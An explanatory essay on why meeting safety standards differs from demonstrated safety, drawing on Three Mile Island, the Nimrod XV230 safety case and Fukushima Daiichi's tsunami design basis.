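# Standards compliance mistaken for demonstrated safety

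## What does it mean to mistake compliance for safety?

Organisations that run dangerous systems, such as nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works, usually have to follow published rules on how to design, build and operate them. Mistaking compliance for safety means treating compliance with these rules as proof that a system is safe. The mistake is easy to make because compliance and safety often go together, but accident inquiries have found systems that complied with the rules and were still unsafe.

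The commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident gave a blunt official account of the problem. In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at the Pennsylvania nuclear power station, and President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island to find out why. The commission, generally called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny, published its report that October.

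Under the heading *Attitudes and Practices*, the commissioners noted "a preoccupation with regulations". They accepted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had to issue rules, but wrote that "regulations alone cannot assure safety". They argued that rules as bulky and complicated as the ones then in force "can serve as a negative factor in nuclear safety", because the utility, its suppliers and the regulator all had to work immensely hard just to make sure that plants met them. The commissioners wanted people instead to regard nuclear power as dangerous by nature and keep asking whether the existing safeguards are enough.

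In their findings on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the commissioners also wrote that its vast body of regulations "tends to focus industry attention narrowly" on meeting the rules rather than on safety. Two of the NRC's practices made this worse. When its staff labelled a safety problem "generic", an individual plant no longer had to solve it before getting a licence, and the commissioners found signs that the label had become a convenient way to put off hard decisions. The NRC was also reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants it had already licensed, and the commissioners found no evidence that, before the accident, anyone had systematically considered improving older plants. A plant could therefore be licensed while a known safety question about its design remained unresolved.

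The Kemeny Commission still wanted a new agency to prescribe strict standards. But it added that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety", and it told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The Commission based these judgements on one accident in one industry, so they are better evidence that rules can draw attention away from safety than of how often this happens.

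### The terms

An imaginary petrol depot is enough to fix the vocabulary. Pipelines fill its storage tanks, and lorries take the petrol away.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the two main international standards bodies for people who draft standards, gives the usual definitions of hazard and risk. A **hazard** is a "potential source of harm", which for a system means a condition that can lead to harm. At the depot, a tank that can overflow while a pipeline fills it is a hazard.

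**Risk** combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely the harmful event is, and how likely they are to avoid or limit the damage. The same tank poses a greater risk in a depot next to houses than in one surrounded by empty fields, although the hazard is the same.

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Something can therefore be safe and still carry some risk. According to the guide, the public often misunderstands "safe" as meaning protected from all hazards, when it means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. The guide recommends dropping the adjective where it adds nothing, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of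 "safety helmet", because readers tend to take it as a guarantee.

These two accounts of safety can disagree about hazards that nobody has recognised. Suppose nobody at the depot has ever thought about overflow. The depot is unsafe if safety means freedom from intolerable risk, but it might count as safe if safety means protection from recognised hazards. The first sense is the useful one for thinking about accidents, because petrol can overflow and burn even if nobody has listed the hazard.

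A **standard** is a published set of requirements for how to design, build, test or manage something. A regulator, a standards body or the organisation itself may issue it. A standard for petrol depots might require a high-level alarm on every tank and a monthly test of each alarm. **Compliance** means meeting the requirements of a standard, rule or stated policy. The depot complies if every tank has its alarm and staff do the monthly tests.

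In an **audit**, someone who did not do the work checks whether the organisation has met its requirements. At the depot, an inspector from an outside firm might spend a day reading a year of alarm-test logs. **Certification** is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, site or organisation meets a standard. If the depot passes the audit, it receives a certificate.

Such a certificate covers less than people tend to assume. The glossary entry *Attestation* from Gaia-X, a European association for data infrastructure, reproduces the definition in ISO/IEC 17000:2020, the international vocabulary for this kind of checking. Attestation, which includes certification, is the issue of a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". According to a note, the statement does not by itself provide any legal guarantee. The definition does not mention safety.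 A certificate is evidence of safety if the requirements were the right ones, but the certifier has vouched only that they were met.

**Process evidence** is evidence about how people developed or managed a system, such as completed reviews, signed plans or the depot's log of monthly alarm tests. **Product evidence** is evidence about the system itself, such as test results, analysis of its failures and inspection of its parts. An engineer who raises the petrol in a tank to the danger mark and hears the alarm sound has product evidence. Both kinds are necessary. One good test in March does not show that the alarm will still work in November, but a well-kept maintenance routine is a reason to think it will. ISO/IEC ask drafters to include guidance on checking whether a protective measure is effective, what risk assessment procedure people followed, and how they documented the outcome. Only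 the first check concerns the tank itself, so an organisation could do very well on the other two with an alarm that does not work.

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, defines a **safety case** in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The depot's safety case would argue that no foreseeable filling error can start a fire that reaches the houses, and would cite the alarm tests, the filling rates and the distance to the fence. The Authority treats compliance with regulations as one of five parts of the case for an aircraft. The others are a clear account of how crews will use the aircraft, the management of its hazards, grounds for confidence in the case itself, and a working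 system for managing safety.

An aircraft can also break a rule without becoming more dangerous. British military operators may depart from a rule if they obtain a waiver or exemption, and the manual's checklist requires them to explain when and how they assessed the departure's effect on the hazards. Whether the aircraft is safe depends on those hazards, which are also worth assessing when it complies with every rule.

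### The compliance argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of laying out safety reasoning that engineers use in many fields besides AI. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence establishes facts one can trust. An argument is the rule that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

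Set out in this way, the inference from compliance to safety has two premises and a conclusion. Call the standard D.

1. This system meets standard D.
2. Systems that meet standard D are acceptably safe.
3. So this system is acceptably safe.

This is the compliance argument. It is logically valid, so if its conclusion is false, at least one of its two premises is false.

Premise 1 gets far more attention than premise 2, since logs, audits and certificates all bear on it. Premise 2, the rule that links compliance to safety, covers every system that will ever meet D, including designs that did not exist when a committee wrote the standard. People seldom write this premise down, which makes it hard to challenge. Tim Kelly, a safety engineering researcher at the University of York whom the Military Aviation Authority cites at length, observed that people who write safety cases often neglect the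 argument and pile up evidence, leaving the link between the evidence and the safety requirements implicit.

If we soften premise 2 to "systems that meet D are usually acceptably safe", the conclusion becomes "this system is probably acceptably safe". In many fields that may be reasonable to believe, though the strength of the evidence from compliance varies with the standard and the system. But the softer version still depends on the same three things being true.

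**Premise 1 is that people did the required work in substance, and did not only record it.** Suppose the depot's log shows twelve alarm tests in twelve months. Each month a technician pressed the test button, which rings the bell without involving the float that senses the petrol level, so the test would pass even if the float were stuck. The log is accurate and the auditor finds nothing wrong with it, but nobody knows whether the alarm works. Premise 1 is false here, because the tests were required to make sure the alarm worked and these tests did not check that.

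Compliance shows that a site is safe only if the standard covers the hazards that matter and uses current data. A petrol depot's standard might cover petrol that spills and ignites on the spot, but omit vapour that drifts over the fence before igniting. Or it might cover floods, but use a fifty-year-old flood map. In either case, staff can meet every requirement properly and remain exposed to these hazards.

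Standards are prone to this because of how they come about. According to the Military Aviation Authority, British workplace rules before 1974 developed industry by industry in reaction to accidents, and keeping them up to date with new technology proved impractical. Parliament responded with a law that sets goals and lets organisations decide how to meet them. Revision also takes time, and the data in a standard become dated between revisions. ISO/IEC meant their guide to apply to existing standards only when they next came up for revision, and they advise reviewing what counts as tolerable risk as technology and knowledge develop.

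Standards also differ in who is supposed to identify and assess the hazards. ISO/IEC explain that for some standards, the drafting committee has already assessed the risk for "specific and known hazards", and a manufacturer can use the standard to show compliance. For others, the users must identify and assess the hazards themselves. According to ISO/IEC, the critical issue for drafters is to determine which of these applies. If the depot's managers believe the committee did the assessment, but the committee left it to them, then nobody did it.

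Compliance is evidence of safety only if the assumptions behind the standard's methods fit the system. Suppose a standard sets the alarm on a petrol tank at a level that gives staff ten minutes to close the valve, based on the pipelines in use when it was written. If a depot connects a new pipeline that delivers petrol three times as fast, staff have only a little over three minutes. The standard covers the right hazard and the alarm is installed and working, but the alarm level was calculated for a slower flow.

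The Military Aviation Authority reports Kelly's view that nobody can argue for safety without considering the specific context of use. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own part. The regulator explains that this works because the setting is stable and well understood. Military aircraft take on varied and sometimes hostile tasks, so the regulator requires one argument that covers aircraft, people and environment together. Lee and colleagues observe that assurance in traditional engineering relies on components that behave predictably, and that once engineers have validated a system, the justification stays largely settled until the next design change or certification cycle. A change that nobody counts as a design change, such as a faster pipeline, can therefore escape review.

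Each of the next three sections describes a case in which one of these conditions failed. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, recorded a hazard analysis that its authors had not done in substance. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant met an accepted tsunami standard that did not cover the wave that hit it. The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification partly on assumptions about pilots that did not fit the aircraft.

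### Sincere error, fraud and rule-breaking

Fraud and plain rule-breaking also produce dangerous systems with tidy records, and they are easily confused with the compliance argument. If the depot's technician fills in the log without going near the tanks, that is fraud, because he knows the record is false and wants others to believe it. If the manager openly cancels the monthly tests to save money, that is rule-breaking, but nobody is misled about premise 1. By contrast, the technician who presses the test button every month and signs the log believes he has tested the alarm, and so do the manager who reads the log and the auditor.

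The Nimrod safety case shows that people can sincerely mistake compliance for safety. According to the Military Aviation Authority, every organisation involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for thirty years, and thought it was merely documenting something it already knew. People who think this way don't feel that they are cutting a corner. They treat the paperwork as a formality, then take its completion as confirmation of what they had assumed.

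Real cases do not always divide cleanly into honest mistakes and deception. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the Nimrod's loss, found incompetence, complacency and cynicism in the making of its safety case. A technician may suspect that pressing the button proves nothing but find it convenient not to ask, which is neither an honest mistake nor the same as faking the log.

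The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Surprise inspections and penalties for false entries can catch the man in the canteen, and enforcement can make the manager restart the tests. These measures would not reveal the stuck float unless an inspector thought to raise the petrol level, and they would not show that the new pipeline had cut ten minutes to three.

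## How did the Nimrod safety case miss the fire that destroyed the aircraft?

The Nimrod was a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF), in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, after refuelling in the air, when a fire broke out low in the fuselage. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire extinguishing system. XV230 exploded and all 14 people on board died. Britain had not lost so many service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

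A Board of Inquiry spent seven months investigating the physical causes of the accident. In December 2007 the Defence Secretary, Des Browne, appointed Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review*, his October 2009 report, concluded that the aircraft's safety case, finished eighteen months before the accident, should have prevented it.

### How the fuel reached the hot duct

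The fire started in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment beside a fuel tank. The bay is supposed to stay free of fuel, but three design changes over twenty years brought heat and fuel together there.

In about 1969 the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carries hot air from one engine to another. Crews could use it to restart an engine they had shut down in flight, according to a Society of Petroleum Engineers summary of the accident. The duct passed through the bottom of the bay, close to fuel pipes, and could reach 400 degrees. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit, the supplementary conditioning pack, so the duct now routinely carried hot air throughout a flight. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment. Refuelling could push fuel out of a blow-off valve on the No. 1 tank, just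 ahead of the bay, and the fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep back in through joints and seals.

Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, call this kind of danger a zonal hazard, an unsafe interaction between two systems caused by their positions relative to each other. An engineer who studies only the duct or only the fuel system may well miss it.

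Some doubt remains about where the fuel came from, because most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it. The Board of Inquiry thought an overflow during refuelling and a leak from a fuel coupling or pipe were about equally likely. Haddon-Cave, who had new evidence, considered the overflow most likely, followed by a leaking coupling, and thought a burst of hot air that damaged the fuel system was much less likely. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But in all three of Haddon-Cave's explanations the fuel reached the same duct, and he had no doubt that the duct ignited it.

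If the overflow account is right, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the valve and the duct would both have worked as designed, on an aircraft that had been maintained and flown correctly. Checking each part against its specification that morning would have found no fault. Finding the hazard required examining how the parts could affect each other, and this should have been done in the safety case.

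### The safety case, 2001 to 2005

New regulations in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft type. Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and, according to *The Nimrod Review*, cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems did the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

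BAE Systems planned its phases of the safety case badly and rushed them. When it handed over its reports in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "Open", meaning nobody had finished dealing with them, and 30% were "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk category. For many of these, it only vaguely recommended further work. The fire hazard from the cross-feed duct, H73, was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

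The project team and QinetiQ could have seen this by reading the reports. But at the handover meetings BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the work and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone to the critical meeting without a proper briefing, and later signed off BAE Systems' work although its staff had not read any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

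That left the project team to rate each outstanding hazard, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, Group Captain George Baber, told the inquest that the grade for an explosion in the dry bay had been "improbable" and should have been higher, which would have led to further action. He also called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe.

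Since a fire there would be catastrophic, the rating depended on how likely one was. The safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The Military Aviation Authority compares this with the service record that Haddon-Cave found, which showed about thirty coupling leaks a year in 1988 and a leak every fortnight among operational aircraft by 2006.

The safety case contained worse mistakes. It credited the bay with a fire detection and suppression system that did not exist. It treated the cross-feed duct as hot only while engines were starting. It relied on insulation to keep the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside, although the insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts. It overlooked the blow-off valve, even though crews had already seen fuel come out of the valve during refuelling and re-enter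 the fuselage.

Each of these errors made the fire look less likely or less serious than it was. This is the pattern one would expect from people who already believed the aircraft was safe, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the Authority chose errors that bear on the accident.

A flight engineer could probably have corrected the mistake about the duct in a minute, but nobody asked one. The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The full safety case was viewable only on a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

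The last chance to correct the safety case came in November 2004, four months before the project team finished it, when the duct that fed the conditioning pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The rupture was direct product evidence about the duct in hazard H73, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call".

### "Paper safety"

Haddon-Cave argued that the whole military system of safety cases, not just the Nimrod's, had slid into "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He listed a dozen shortcomings and repeated them in full in his 2017 lecture.

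Haddon-Cave criticized the documents as too long, hard to understand, and far more expensive than the issues they dealt with warranted. They gave trivial hazards the same space as catastrophic ones. He suspected that some of the bulk was there to justify the invoice and make the documents seem substantial.

He also objected to who wrote the safety cases. Project teams routinely paid outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, while the people who flew and repaired it had little or no say. The consultants tended to work from design and compliance paperwork that was decades old, so they described the aircraft as designed and left out the wear and deterioration of an old fleet.

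The remaining complaints, about reasoning and use, come closest to the compliance argument. Authors produced safety cases because a regulation required them, often to a mechanical format, and tended to reach the answer the customer wanted. They argued that the aircraft was safe when they should have looked for ways it might not be. Auditors then paid more attention to how a safety case was produced than to whether its contents were right, and afterwards the document went unused.

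The Nimrod safety case had nearly all of these faults. Haddon-Cave's list shows what can go wrong, but he did not say how often each fault occurs. He said the complaints were old, since Lord Cullen had heard much the same about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash.

Haddon-Cave also referred readers to Tim Kelly's January 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?* Kelly described seven traps, which the Military Aviation Authority now reproduces for people writing safety cases.

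- **The apologetic safety case.** Engineers write it after the design is final, when an honest answer might force an expensive redesign. So they stitch together the best case they can from whatever evidence there is.
- **The document-centric view.** People think the aim is to produce a document. Kelly considered this the biggest trap, and early Ministry of Defence guidance encouraged it by defining a safety case as a "set of documentation".
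- **The approximation to the truth.** The authors smooth over the rough edges. They might claim that they have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and point to the hazard log, when the log tells a messier story.
- **The prescriptive safety case.** The authors work through a standard clause by clause, or reuse an old structure, and lose sight of whether the result is convincing for this system.
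- **Shelf-ware.** Nobody opens the safety case again once the customer has accepted it.
- **An imbalance of skills.** An organisation has people who can assemble a safety case but too few who can pick one apart.
- **The illusion of pictures.** Authors often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram that links claims to the evidence for them. A large coloured diagram can give both its makers and its readers a confidence that the argument has not earned.

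The Nimrod safety case fell into the first trap almost unavoidably, because the aircraft's design was already thirty years old when work on the case began. Any old system presents this difficulty. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised against reconstructing the safety case that the designers should have written at the time. They thought it was better to identify hazards, check the controls on each one and decide what to fix first.

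They also argued that, because no system is absolutely safe, the main claim of a safety case should be that "the risks are controlled", and the case should point out where they are not. Haddon-Cave built on this by recommending that safety cases be renamed "Risk Cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one concise Risk Case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. The regulator and the armed services would write it, with a major role for crews and maintainers. It would follow six principles with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

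For H73, a short document written at Kinloss would very likely have had the right facts about the duct. The new name seems less likely to have helped, because a team willing to rate a fuel and hot-pipe hazard "Tolerable" without a proper basis could just as easily have written "controlled". Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases, and in 2017 he still called them "invaluable" when used properly.

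### Too much compliance, or too little?

Much of what Haddon-Cave found was failure to follow rules, although phrases like "paper safety" suggest an organisation that followed them and lost sight of their purpose. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the project team did not follow its own Safety Management Plan and failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ's sign-off went against the relevant regulations and standards. One company that worked on the safety review between 2001 and 2004 later accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own internal procedures. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* reproduces that statement without naming the company.

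There is a reasonable argument that the Nimrod needed more compliance with existing rules. If the people involved had followed those rules, a competent reader would have gone through BAE Systems' reports before anyone accepted them and noticed that two in five hazards were still open.

I don't think a careful reading would have caught all the errors. Someone in an office could see that the hazard list was unfinished, but finding out that the fire suppression system didn't exist or that the duct stayed hot for the whole flight took a person who knew the aircraft, or a visit to the hangar. The Review faults the project team for not involving the operators enough, but a rule requiring operators to attend meetings wouldn't ensure that anyone there asked good questions.

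The Nimrod is therefore weak evidence that a system can fully satisfy a sound standard and still be dangerous, because nobody fully satisfied the standard. It is much better evidence for the narrower claim that an organisation can produce every document a standard calls for, and get them accepted, without doing the analysis those documents are supposed to record. The first premise of the compliance argument was false, and the customer believed it.

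BAE Systems' behaviour at the handover complicates this. It hid the gaps from its customer, so the mistake was not purely an innocent one of inference. But concealment can't explain the rating of H73, because by then the project team was rating the outstanding hazards itself and knew which they were. "Tolerable" was its own judgement. The coroner said that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave rejected this as unjustified and blamed structure, culture and procedure.

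*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites Haddon-Cave's judgement in the Review, that a properly prepared safety case would have saved XV230, to support the view that safety cases are crucial so long as people use them effectively. That view may be right, but the judgement is counterfactual, and competent hazard analysis is what would have saved the aircraft. A good analysis in another format would presumably have found the same hot pipe.

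Another explanation emphasises budget cuts and upheaval over compliance. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the thirteenth chapter of the Review, traces the decline to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported the ministry's aircraft in service, had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years, amid repeated reorganisations and while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for Nimrods. An airworthiness team warned in July 1998 that the force was trying to sustain its old level of activity with far fewer people. Notes of a meeting that September dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained why Baber and a colleague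 neglected the safety case, but he did not excuse them.

A critic who publishes on the websites *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* and *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* argues that the decline began with a policy of 1987–88, a decade before Haddon-Cave's starting point. The critic says that the ministry cut the direct airworthiness budget by 28% three times in a row from 1991, which would have left about 37% of it if each cut applied to what remained after the last. The critic also says that Haddon-Cave praised the RAF's chief engineer of those years while blaming officers who came later, and that the regulations already called for continuous work on a safety case long before 2001.

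A committed opponent of the Review makes these claims, and they deserve checking against the ministry's own papers. The critic says that one cut appears in a 1992 airworthiness report on the Chinook helicopter. If the critic is right, the named officers inherited much of the problem, and the ministry had been ignoring its own rules for longer than Haddon-Cave believed. The statements about the duct and the missing fire suppression system would still be wrong.

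### What the ministry changed

Bob Ainsworth, by then Defence Secretary, accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations on 16 December 2009, and Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the decision in a statement that day. The Ministry of Defence (2016) also counted 84 when it answered a freedom of information request. It had accepted 62 in full and 18 in principle, and rejected four. Some later accounts give a different total, such as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, which gives 90.

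One of the four would have renamed safety cases "Risk Cases". Another would have set up a professional body for safety experts, and a third would have renamed a senior post, "DG Change". The fourth would have made the new regulator responsible for clearing aircraft for service. Blackburn's *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable* quotes Ainsworth telling Parliament that the heads of the individual services must keep that responsibility while the regulator provided assurance.

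The name may not matter much, but the ministry's definition also kept the claim that an aircraft "is safe", which Haddon-Cave and the York engineers distrusted. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry created in April 2010, still asks for a case that makes this claim.

The Authority became fully operational in February 2012. The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) recorded that outside auditors were satisfied in 2014 that the ministry had implemented the Review's recommendations as intended.

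The safety cases had improved less than this suggests. The Military Aviation Authority reports that, despite good intentions, they were "all too often" simply a store of evidence with nothing to connect it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. Its audits found that people poorly understood how to develop a robust safety case, especially while the ministry was buying an aircraft and bringing it into service. Problems that were discovered later often had to be managed by restricting what crews could do with the aircraft.

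The Authority does not quantify "all too often", so it is hard to say how widespread the problem was. But this is the regulator's description of the system it was set up to repair, written after its auditors had marked the repairs as done. The Authority commissioned a study from Niteworks, a partnership between the ministry, industry and universities. In October 2016, Niteworks recommended that the regulations define a safety case as an argument, tied to how crews use the aircraft and maintained throughout the aircraft's life. The Authority accepted this and rewrote its rules and guidance.

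## Why did Fukushima Daiichi flood when it met the accepted tsunami standard?

The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had not done the analysis it was supposed to record. Engineers at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's north-east coast, did the analysis that the accepted standard called for and repeated it when better data arrived. The plant still flooded because the standard did not cover the kind of earthquake that caused the tsunami.

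On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started when the earthquake cut the power lines. About fifty minutes later a tsunami roughly 13 metres high flooded the ground where Units 1 to 4 stood, 10 metres above the sea. Water up to 5.5 metres deep surrounded the buildings and entered the basements through doorways, air intakes and pipe openings. It wrecked pumps, generators, batteries and switchboards. A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and within three days the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 had melted.

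The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) held a licence for the plant based on a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and by 2009 it had prepared for one of 6.1 metres. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) and the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) both give these figures, measured from a marker at Onahama Port about 0.7 metres below mean sea level.

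### A design height from one wave

The government issued permits for the six reactors between 1966 and 1972. For each one TEPCO needed a design basis, the set of events that the plant must withstand. In May 1960 a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile had sent a tsunami across the Pacific, and the water at Onahama, 50 kilometres south of the site, had reached 3.122 metres. TEPCO adopted that height. (The National Research Council remarks that the millimetres have no significance.)

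The land at the site originally stood 30 to 35 metres above the sea. TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of it and put Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres, Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres, and the seawater intake pumps at 4 metres. The low site made cooling water cheaper to pump and let the builders set the reactors on firm rock. Because the design tsunami was 3.1 metres, a height of 10 metres seemed more than enough.

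But the historical record behind that judgement was short. The earthquakes TEPCO used to check the site went back only to 1611, and none of them was a large earthquake in the stretch of the Japan Trench opposite Fukushima. The trench is the deep-sea boundary where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. Further north, in Iwate and Miyagi, past tsunamis had reached about 38 metres.

Engineers in other countries also relied on historical records in the 1960s, but according to the IAEA they compensated for short records by increasing the size of the largest known earthquake and assuming it would strike at the closest point to the site. Japanese practice did not include this step. The IAEA adds that planners could have looked at similar coasts elsewhere, since Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964 had earthquakes above magnitude 9 on the same belt of plate boundaries as Japan. The Chilean earthquake,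 from which TEPCO took its 3.1 metre tsunami height, was therefore also evidence that a fault much closer to the plant might produce a similar earthquake.

The problem with the plant's tsunami estimate is easier to see now than it was in the 1960s, when scientists were only beginning to accept plate tectonics. They had no scale that properly measured the largest earthquakes until the late 1970s. By the 1990s, lack of knowledge was a weak excuse, but the tsunami estimate in the licence had not changed.

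### The 2002 method

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a method for calculating the highest tsunami a nuclear plant should expect, and every Japanese utility adopted it.

1. The engineer takes a fixed list of earthquake sources around Japan, modelled on historical earthquakes and tsunamis.
2. A computer simulates the tsunami from each source many times, with small changes to the position, depth and angle of the fault to allow for uncertainty.
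3. The highest and lowest water levels at the site become the "design tsunami".
4. The engineer checks the simulations against historical records. The design tsunami has to exceed every past tsunami at the site.

TEPCO ran 145 tsunami simulations for Fukushima Daiichi. The highest water, 5.7 metres, came from simulating the 1938 earthquake off Fukushima at magnitude 8 instead of its actual 7.9. This was well above the seawater pumps, so TEPCO raised them. The IAEA could not establish whether TEPCO had raised whole pumps or only their motors.

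The method accounted carefully for uncertainty about the earthquakes on its list, but not for the possibility that the list was missing one. The list had no source in the trench opposite Fukushima because nobody had a record of a large earthquake there, so TEPCO could have run 145,000 simulations without finding the problem. The method also covered only the height of the water, leaving the force of the wave, the debris it carries and the sand it shifts to future work.

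### The information that pointed higher

But in the same year, 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO did not change its design height, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not ask it to. In 2007 the Cabinet Office's Central Disaster Management Council also decided not to plan for a large earthquake off Fukushima, because it was unclear whether planners could assume one where none had ever occurred.

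In 2006 TEPCO analysts also presented a trial probabilistic calculation at an engineering conference. It put the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at the site between one in 100,000 and one in a million. TEPCO did not treat this as a real estimate of the frequency. If the result had been right, such a wave would have been 10 to 100 times rarer than the once-in-10,000-years event that international guidance normally uses for design.

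Geological evidence suggested otherwise. The Jogan tsunami of 869 had swept over the coast north of the plant and left layers of sand. A 2001 study of such deposits suggested that very large tsunamis struck this part of Japan every 800 to 1,100 years. Interest grew after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, and in 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake and colleagues proposed a model of the Jogan earthquake with a source extending from off Miyagi to off Fukushima.

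TEPCO put that model into the JSCE method and got waves of 8.7 to 9.2 metres, which would have swamped the pumps but stayed below the reactor buildings. It then drilled for deposits along the coast. Two boreholes north of the plant contained traces of the tsunami and three to the south did not. TEPCO thought this fitted the model poorly and proposed more surveys. At a government committee hearing in June 2009, a senior geologist warned about tsunamis of the Jogan type.

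TEPCO's other trial calculation in 2008 used the government's 2002 assessment. The assessment did not include a wave model, so TEPCO took one from an 1896 earthquake more than 100 kilometres to the north and placed it in the trench off Fukushima. In the calculation, the water reached 8.4 to 10.2 metres in front of the reactors and ran up to 15.7 metres on the southern part of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres.

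The table gives TEPCO's estimates beside what happened in 2011.

| Year | Basis | Height at the shore | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Water level at Onahama in 1960 | 3.1 m | Put the pumps at 4 m and Units 1–4 at 10 m |
| 2002 | JSCE method | 5.7 m | Raised the pumps |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Nothing, as both were below 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial with the Jogan earthquake | 8.7–9.2 m | Called for more study |
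| 2008 | Trial with an earthquake in the trench | 8.4–10.2 m (15.7 m on site) | Called for more study |
| 2009 | JSCE method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised the pumps again |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 m (15.5 m on site) | |

The close match between 15.7 and 15.5 metres is partly luck. The 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one TEPCO had modelled, and several trains of waves happened to reach the plant at almost the same time and reinforce each other. But the trial calculation was useful without being exact, because any water on the ground around Units 1 to 4 threatened the basements where the generators were.

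In 2008 TEPCO calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres, but in 2009 it raised its pumps to suit 6.1 metres, the figure from the accepted method. It sent the higher figure for review. The utilities asked the JSCE to reconsider its list of tsunami sources, which TEPCO expected to take until about 2012, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up an internal group to study protective measures. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), a study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says that TEPCO reported the 2008 results to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

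TEPCO later said it had not acted in the meantime because there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, the Jogan evidence was incomplete, and Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake was credible in the trench. It also said that the JSCE method was the applicable standard, which other utilities used and official bodies had not contradicted. This last reason was about compliance rather than earthquakes, and TEPCO was using it to set aside its own evidence about the site.

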